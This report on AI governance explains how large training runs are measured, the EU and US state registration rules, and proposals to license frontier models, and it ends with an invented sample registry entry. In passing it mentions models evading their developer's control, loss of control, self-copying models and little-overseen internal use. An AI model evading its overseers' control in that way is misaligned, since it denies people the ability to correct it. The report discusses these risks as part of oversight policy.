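# Licensing or Registering Large AI Training Runs: Effects on Competition and Accountability

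## What registering or licensing a training run means, and what the law requires now

A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a small number of companies carry out nearly all of them. Some lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed requiring developers to register such runs with a government or get a licence for them. Under registration, a developer files specified facts with a public authority and can proceed without waiting for an answer. Under licensing, the activity is unlawful until the authority permits it, much as a drug maker may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it.

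Supporters expect registration or licensing rules to show who is training what, on which data, and who must answer if a model causes harm. Opponents expect them to protect the largest companies from competition, give officials too much discretion and slow domestic developers down. The argument is hard to follow because people use "register" and "license" loosely, and either word may refer to a rule about a company, a computation, a product or a building. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any of the three American states with a law on the most advanced models requires a developer to get permission to train one. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require developers to register themselves, but not their training runs.

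### What goes into a training run, and how to measure one

A language model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, software feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the one that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further by fine-tuning, which uses smaller sets of chosen examples, and by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

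A training run needs chips, data and staff. Chips are easier to inspect than the other two because they sit in large buildings, draw a great deal of electricity and come from few manufacturers. Data can be copied in minutes, and the staff's know-how leaves little that an inspector could count. This is a large part of why legislators chose computation as the measure of a run's size. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a run's size is the total number of FLOP used. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies.

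The usual estimate is simple:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs for each parameter on each token. To make a prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. To learn from the error, the software then works backwards through the model, using about 2 operations to pass the error back to earlier layers and about 2 more to work out how the parameter should change.

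A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would be roughly the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. Training it would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that the American state laws use. The developer would therefore have to notify the European Commission, but the run would not bring it under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Reaching 10^26 would take about 1.1 trillion parameters on the same data, or about 42 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

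The formula is approximate. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those active parameters count. The formula also omits some of the arithmetic that relates distant parts of a long text to one another. These details matter little for a run well above or below a threshold, but a developer close to it would have to rely on its own logs.

Someone who does not know the parameter count can calculate the same total by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve, and the running time. Suppose a developer has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Together the chips perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second, and the run in the example takes them about 65 days. A data-centre owner can therefore often estimate the size of a customer's run without seeing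 the model.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's frontier AI law, counts the compute used in the original run together with any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Illinois uses the same wording. A developer that trained the example model and later spent another 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning would reach a total just over 10^26 FLOP, possibly many months after the original run ended. Critics dispute whether any compute threshold catches the right runs, but a developer can at least work out in advance whether a planned run will exceed it.

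### From notification to licensing

The lightest duty is notification, in which the developer tells an authority, usually once, that a model or training run has crossed a threshold. Under registration, the developer files a set of facts, keeps them up to date, and is listed in a registry, which may be public or confidential. The authority can penalise a developer for failing to file or for filing false information, but it does not decide whether the training goes ahead.

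Published disclosure makes information public, whereas a registry may hold it for officials only. In the American laws, disclosure mostly consists of a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits the gravest risks, and a report that accompanies each new model. In an independent audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it said it would. In a pre-release review, which may be voluntary or compulsory, government staff examine the finished model before others receive it. Licensing goes furthest, because the authority can refuse permission, attach conditions to it and, in most licensing systems, withdraw it later.

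These duties cannot be ranked simply by how much they burden a company. A detailed public report can be more burdensome than a short confidential filing, and a compulsory review with a fixed time limit and no power of refusal delays a release without licensing it. A licence differs from the other duties because the authority can refuse it, but whether the authority has that power is not always clear from a statute's opening words. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the costs. This is a registration requirement, though it is worded like a licensing rule, because the section contains no test that a developer could fail and gives the office no stated ground for rejecting a complete and truthful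 filing. The office does prescribe the form and may require further information in it, so the duty could expand somewhat.

New York registers companies rather than individual training runs. The filing covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the resulting public list shows which companies have declared themselves large frontier developers, but not how many runs each has under way or how large those runs are.

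President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023), which is no longer in force, came much closer to a registry of training runs. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report "any ongoing or planned activities" to train the models it covered. Such a duty applies to developers before a model is finished, and it obliges the government to keep commercially sensitive plans secret.

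Other rules apply when a model is released. The state laws require a developer to publish a report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others, and China's filing system covers services offered to the public. Such rules leave a gap, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. The New York and Illinois texts address this by separately requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

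A rule may also apply to the data centre, in which case whoever holds the machines must comply, and that may not be the developer. The White House order of 2023 covered both the largest training runs and the computing clusters capable of hosting them. These were clusters in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 chips of the kind in the example above. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full theoretical speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of that speed.

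### The European and state rules at December 2026

The American laws use the same terms. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training one. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

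| Rule | Who must comply | What they file or publish | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification duty | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, with supporting information | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
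| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports; no registration | In force since 1 January 2026; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Registration by large developers, plus framework, model reports and incident reports | Register by 1 January 2027 and renew every two years; incidents within 72 hours | $1,000 a day for failing to register; otherwise $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
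| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Statement from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | As in New York |

The EU duty depends on how much computation is used to train a model, regardless of the provider's revenue. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must then notify the Commission. Because developers allocate their computing budget in advance, a provider can know well before the run ends that its model will exceed the threshold. A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. If the Commission disagrees, the provider may still continue but must meet further duties, including testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission publishes a list of these models. The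 notification duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A separate provision requires providers to publish a summary of their training data.

California was the first state to legislate, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The act requires developers to publish how they govern and reduce risk, disclose more about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). SB 53 creates no registry, and companies do not need the state's approval before adopting a risk framework. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that because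 companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design and disclose their own risk practices and equips public bodies to verify their claims.

The New York and Illinois texts define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that defames someone or a hiring tool that discriminates falls outside the definition, though other laws may apply.

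New York's registration is open. The state's Department of Financial Services runs it through a new office called DIGIT, which opened the portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large frontier developer must give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal place of business and each office in New York;
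- its owners;
- a first, second and third contact, for inquiries from the state or other public bodies.

In the ownership field, a privately held developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, or who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer lists only holders of 50 per cent or more, so the list may well be empty for a company with widely spread shares. Developers must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the facts change materially or a frontier model changes owner. The office publishes the list of filers without their contact details.

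New York's law provides for the department to recover the full cost of administering it from large frontier developers in pro rata shares, rather than through a fixed fee. The section doesn't cap the amount or specify what the shares are proportional to. Because only a few companies are on the list, each will pay a noticeable share of the office's budget, but the amount will be very small relative to the company's own budget.

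The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day plus any assessment owed, after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company required to file. Under other provisions of the act, which carry larger penalties, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A missing registration arguably also counts as a missing required document, in which case the developer could face these penalties on top of the daily fine.

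Under the New York State Assembly text, smaller frontier developers, those that have passed 10^26 operations but not $500 million in revenue, must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and publish a basic report on each new model. The clause on the Attorney General's penalties mentions only large frontier developers. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research, gives private citizens no right to sue under it, and exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. From 2028 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year.

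Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, whose registration duty closely resembles New York's. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement and paying a fee, and violations carry a penalty of up to $1,000 a day, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary of the bill by the law firm McDermott. Illinois also requires developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out as a significant step beyond the other two states.

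The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that the Senate passed, sets out how the audit works. Neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not assess whether the model is safe, and a developer with an undemanding framework could in principle pass.

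New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rule. The engrossed Illinois text would allow compliance with a designated federal standard to replace compliance with the whole act, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the act's.

### The federal position

The 2023 White House order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Companies developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to report continuously on their training activities and how they protected them from intruders, on who owned and held the model's parameters,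 and on how the model performed when testers tried to provoke dangerous behaviour.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because the drafters were concerned about biological weapons, which a much smaller specialised model might help someone develop. The order also required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Each report would at least identify the customer and disclose that the run existed.

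None of this required companies to get permission. It was in effect compulsory, confidential registration, and it was the American measure most directly concerned with training runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it did not issue a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

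The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, sets no compute threshold. Instead, the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer therefore cannot tell from its FLOP count whether a model is covered, but it may ask the government for a determination while the model is still in development.

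The order provides for a voluntary pre-release review of covered models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would then choose together which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines the review.

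The order also bars anyone from reading its section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause stops officials from using the order as the legal basis for a licence. It does not bind Congress or mention the states, so people overstate it when they describe it as a federal ban on licensing.

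In September 2026 six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. Dates followed in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. If the companies keep these pledges, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The pledges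 are voluntary, though, and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

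## The case for requiring a licence

Large developers in New York and Illinois will soon have to file paperwork, but they can then train any model and face penalties later if they break a rule. Supporters of licensing think the most capable models should need approval first. They argue that some harms, such as an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, cannot be undone, so a fine or lawsuit afterwards would come too late for the victims. They add that a model can do damage even before its release, because a thief can copy the parameters or an insider can misuse them.

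The threat of paying damages also deters a company only up to the amount it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company could pay $100 billion before it went bankrupt. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it would gain from any release it expected to earn more than $1 billion. Fines under the state laws add little to this deterrent. New York's largest fine is $3 million, which is 0.3 per cent of the $1 billion in damage that the act sets as the threshold for catastrophic risk.

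None of this shows that a regulator would judge the risk better than the company does. The argument is also weak where victims could get full compensation through the courts, which is one reason licensing proposals concentrate on catastrophes.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke licences. Under his proposal, the agency would also set safety standards, and independent auditors would check that companies met them.

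Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller rationale in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* identifies several difficulties that ordinary product rules handle badly. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without the developer expecting or noticing them. Once many people are using a model, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly beyond the developer's control, and anyone who obtains a copy can get round its safeguards.

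The paper proposed that developers assess these risks before release, with outside experts checking the work. The results would determine whether the developer released the model freely, released it with safeguards or withheld it. The paper tentatively suggested "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI" as one option, alongside a supervisory authority that could punish breaches, and warned that overregulation could stifle innovation.

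Caution about licensing development is understandable, because a regulator can test a model at release but has only a plan to review before training. If dangerous abilities do arrive unexpectedly, an official reading the plan is unlikely to foresee them any better than the developer. This unpredictability makes a licence attractive, but it also leaves the regulator with little evidence for deciding whether to permit training.

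### An approval procedure from application to monitoring

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) deals with this difficulty by spreading the decision over the model's life. The procedure is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft.

A developer planning a run above a large compute threshold would have to apply before starting. If satisfied, the regulator would grant a Training Authorization, in effect an approved training plan. It would specify the model, the timetable and how the developer expects the model's abilities to grow during training. It would also record that the regulator had verified the agreed safety and security measures. Security measures must be in place before training starts because even a partly trained model is worth stealing.

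While the regulator monitored the run, it and the developer would draw up a Certification Basis, the list of requirements that the finished model must meet before anyone can lawfully deploy it. The developer would plan experiments to test each requirement. One requirement might be that the model gives a biology graduate no substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. To test this, the developer might give two groups of graduates the same planning task, let only one group use the model, and have experts mark the results without knowing who had used it. Agreeing on the test beforehand makes it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the results.

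Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and Salvador recommends using them to estimate how the model's abilities are developing. If a checkpoint saved halfway through training already had the abilities forecast for the finished model, the regulator would learn that the forecast was wrong while there was still time to intervene.

After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would verify them and compare the results with the list. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating the conditions for its lawful use. The card would come with instructions for continued safety, which set out the safety and security measures the developer must maintain after release. Aircraft manufacturers must similarly supply instructions for keeping a certified aircraft airworthy. Monitoring has to continue after release because people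 may discover new abilities in a model or find ways to enhance it, as Anderljung and colleagues point out.

Salvador acknowledges several obstacles. A developer could use an uncertified model internally, where outsiders might not notice. Someone would also have to write a list of requirements complete enough to establish that a model is ready, and devise a reliable experiment for each one. Salvador's most urgent recommendations include better evaluation methods and work on defining those requirements, so the procedure was not yet usable in 2024. A regulator that started before the tests were good enough would have to either reject models without having found a fault or approve models it did not understand.

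### How far drugs and aircraft are a guide

Salvador introduces the case for approval with a mass poisoning in 1937. An American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

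Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a minimum programme of experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. The analogy is strongest on information and incentives. A drug company and an AI developer both know far more about their products than the government does, and neither has much commercial reason to pay for tests that might count against it unless permission to sell depends on them. Salvador adds that few models would need review, and that developers build them in a fairly standard sequence, so a regulator could match its checks to that sequence.

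Carpenter and Ezell found that drug regulation fits AI poorly in other respects. An AI product is harder to define. A drug has a fixed composition, a stated use and a dose, whereas a model changes whenever its developer fine-tunes it and can do more when someone connects it to other software. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the service. And the harm may spread well beyond the people who chose to use the product.

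Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms themselves, meaning that nobody can put a credible probability on them. Uncertainty in drug trials is easier to measure. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, regulators can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. Testers who fail 3,000 times to get a model to help with a weapon have shown much less, because a determined attacker may try something that none of them thought of. Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly, but that governments could overcome some of the problems by learning from other kinds of AI rules and improving the tests.

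Salvador cites aviation's safety record, with only two deaths in American commercial flying between 2010 and 2024 and more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Certification also draws on decades of accident investigations, and AI has no equivalent yet. The record is good evidence that licensing can work in a mature industry, but weaker evidence that it would work in a new one whose regulator depends on the companies for expertise.

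### What OpenAI and Anthropic want government to be able to stop

By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for much less than Altman had in 2023. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would do the evaluation once it had the staff and equipment. CAISI would examine the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response.

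If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The 1938 drug law also gave officials a short deadline, but it let them refuse before time ran out. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would face pressure from publicity and the courts, since a company that ignored a published warning would struggle to defend itself after an accident. OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties gradually and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Even this version would probably take years to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most of what the system needs does not exist yet, including definitions of its thresholds and institutions to carry out assessments.

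Eight days later Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block AI releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had favoured disclosure laws while the dangers were still hard to specify, because he feared that early rules would impose useless paperwork and miss the real risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had made the danger concrete. He argues that the government should now treat frontier models like aircraft and be able to have their release "blocked or reversed". He probably chose the FAA over the FDA as his template deliberately, since he complains in the same essay that drug approval typically takes seven to eight years and that AI-designed medicines could overload the process. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the plan went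 far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and was sure to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its lead.

The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) is more restrained than the aviation comparison suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. An agency could act only after one of these violations:

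- the developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, which legislators could combine. They could require it to go to court for each remedy, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

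That last restraint would give the outside evaluator a lot of influence, and the developer would at first choose the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient one. It suggests having government agencies rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a halt to AI development, but argues that companies must slow down enough to handle it safely. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release, under a defined administrative process. Developers could not use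 a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls these principles "close to a license to train". That fairly describes the reach of the government's power, but a licence would require developers to wait for approval, whereas Amodei's proposal, as worded, lets them proceed unless the government intervenes. Of the detailed plans, only Salvador's is a licence in the strict sense.

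| Proposal | Power over training | Power over internal use | Power over release | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador, 2024 | Can refuse authorisation | Can forbid it before certification | Can refuse certification | Training and release stay unlawful |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | None | None | Can only recommend changes | Release goes ahead after the deadline |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | None | Arguably, if "deployment" includes it | Can seek a ban after a listed violation | Release goes ahead |
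| Amodei, November 2026 | Can block if the risk is unacceptable | Same | Same | Work goes ahead, apart from the waiting period |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the blocking power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits. But Lifland thinks disputes over its use are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and would rather limit the computation that companies use for AI research.

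Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This matters for accountability because a licensed developer could otherwise tell an injured person that the government had approved the model.

### The bill that one senator stopped

Congress has enacted none of these plans. On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. The bill would have made reviews of frontier models mandatory. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (Belmore, 2026). There was no vote, so the episode is weak evidence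 of how much support the bill had.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the same day. Earlier that month, Senate negotiators had been working on a draft with a stronger power, which would have let the government block unsafe models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also have placed a legal duty of care on AI companies, but it would have overridden state AI laws.

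Many supporters of binding rules thought that was too much to concede. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked for enforceable government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, Parekh notes, but it would still need President Trump's signature.

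### Whether a licence would restrain speech

A federal licence would also have to comply with the First Amendment. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops someone from speaking or publishing in advance, and American courts are more hostile to it than to punishment afterwards. Advocates of licensing want the government to act before harm occurs. If releasing a model counts as speech, acting that early would make the licence suspect as a prior restraint.

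Opponents can point to the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required an export licence before he could publish encryption source code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules soon afterwards. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed.

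The free-speech objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's parameters for anyone to download. Even then, the comparison with source code is imperfect, because programmers read code to learn from one another and nobody reads billions of parameters that way. The objection is weaker still against a licence to train, since a company running a computation in its own data centre isn't yet communicating anything.

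Procedure could matter as much as classification. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed advance review only if the censor went promptly to court, carried the burden of proof there, and held the film back only briefly. One of Anthropic's options comes close to this because the agency would have to sue, and any emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Salvador's scheme, in which a developer must wait for approval, would be more open to challenge.

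### Whether release is the right moment to check

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues on more practical grounds that regular assessments of each company's best models would work better than checks at release. A developer may have used a model internally for months before selling it, and the risks of theft and loss of control exist throughout that time. Developers also update their products constantly, so a regulator that checks releases has to keep deciding which updates count as new models.

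OpenAI and Anthropic already accept part of this argument in their proposals. OpenAI accepts that evaluations before release may not show governments how models' abilities develop over time, and would add periodic assessments by certified outsiders. Anthropic wants a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than those the company offers to customers.

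Under a fixed schedule of one assessment every six months, a model that came into use at a random time would wait three months on average to be assessed, and almost six at worst. Amodei's November proposal would avoid this delay by requiring a risk assessment whenever training or internal use begins. Regular assessments also give the government information without the power to act on it, though Congress could add that power.

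The consequences of missing a check depend on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after an unfavourable assessment. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so the last check that could prevent the harm is the one before release.

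## The case for registration without permission

A licensing authority needs a list of the models companies are building and some standard for refusing one. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments lacked even the list. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, then headed the Carnegie Endowment, which published the essay, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They wrote that officials knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and that each company could only guess what its competitors had.

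Governments know far more about other industries. In the United States, every car has an identification number and an entry in a state register, drug makers register their factories, and companies register public share offerings. Other rules depend on these lists. American law already restricts exports of sensitive technology and bans biological weapons, but officials can't apply either rule to a model they don't know exists.

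In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) calls this a problem of "legibility", a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott. Early states mapped fields and imposed surnames to tell who owed tax on what. She thinks frontier models are unusually hard for a state to see. A government worried about a car can buy one and crash it, and many earlier inventors had to publish their methods to get a patent. But frontier developers keep their methods secret, and academics can't afford to build comparable models to experiment on.

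The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because the EU has since required notification and three American states have required published reports. But no US law requires a developer to tell the federal government what it is training.

Hadfield and her co-authors propose registration rather than licensing because they don't think anyone yet knows what a licence should require. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues worked out the proposal in detail in *AI Model Registries* (2024). They accept that licensing works in mature industries, but thought AI safety tests were still too immature for it. Hadfield was one of the report's four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it.

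### Who would file, and when

Under this design, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when running;
- its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and either the data came mainly from a high-risk field or the model had demonstrably made dangerous work in such a field easier for newcomers.

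The high-risk fields include nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and models that can copy or improve themselves. McKernon and colleagues offered the numbers as an example. They chose them to leave out everything released before 2024 and expected regulators to keep revising them.

The developer would file before giving the public access to the model. If it filed earlier, it would not yet know what the model could do or how much computation fine-tuning would take, and it would have to file for many experimental models that it never released. But the registry would then list finished models rather than training runs, and would miss any model that a company used only internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally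 to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before release, and they want governments eventually to see models during development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government before starting a frontier training run. This requirement comes closer to the original aim of finding out who is training the largest models.

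Developers often release new versions of their models, so the design groups versions into families. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable version by about 20 per cent in size, computation, training data or a measured dangerous ability, or if it came out some years after the first. Otherwise the developer would report only the version's name. Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought would keep developers constantly busy without revealing much more.

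Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model, and nothing else.

### A sample entry

The following entry is invented, but its fields follow the recommendations of McKernon and colleagues.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkmoor AI, Inc., a Delaware corporation; address, tax number, emergency contact |
| Model | Larkmoor 4 family, version 4.0; public release planned for 2 March 2027 |
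| Openness | Closed: users cannot obtain the parameters, training data or source code |
| Size | 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active for each token |
| Computation | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Training data | 60 trillion tokens of text, images and recorded human speech |
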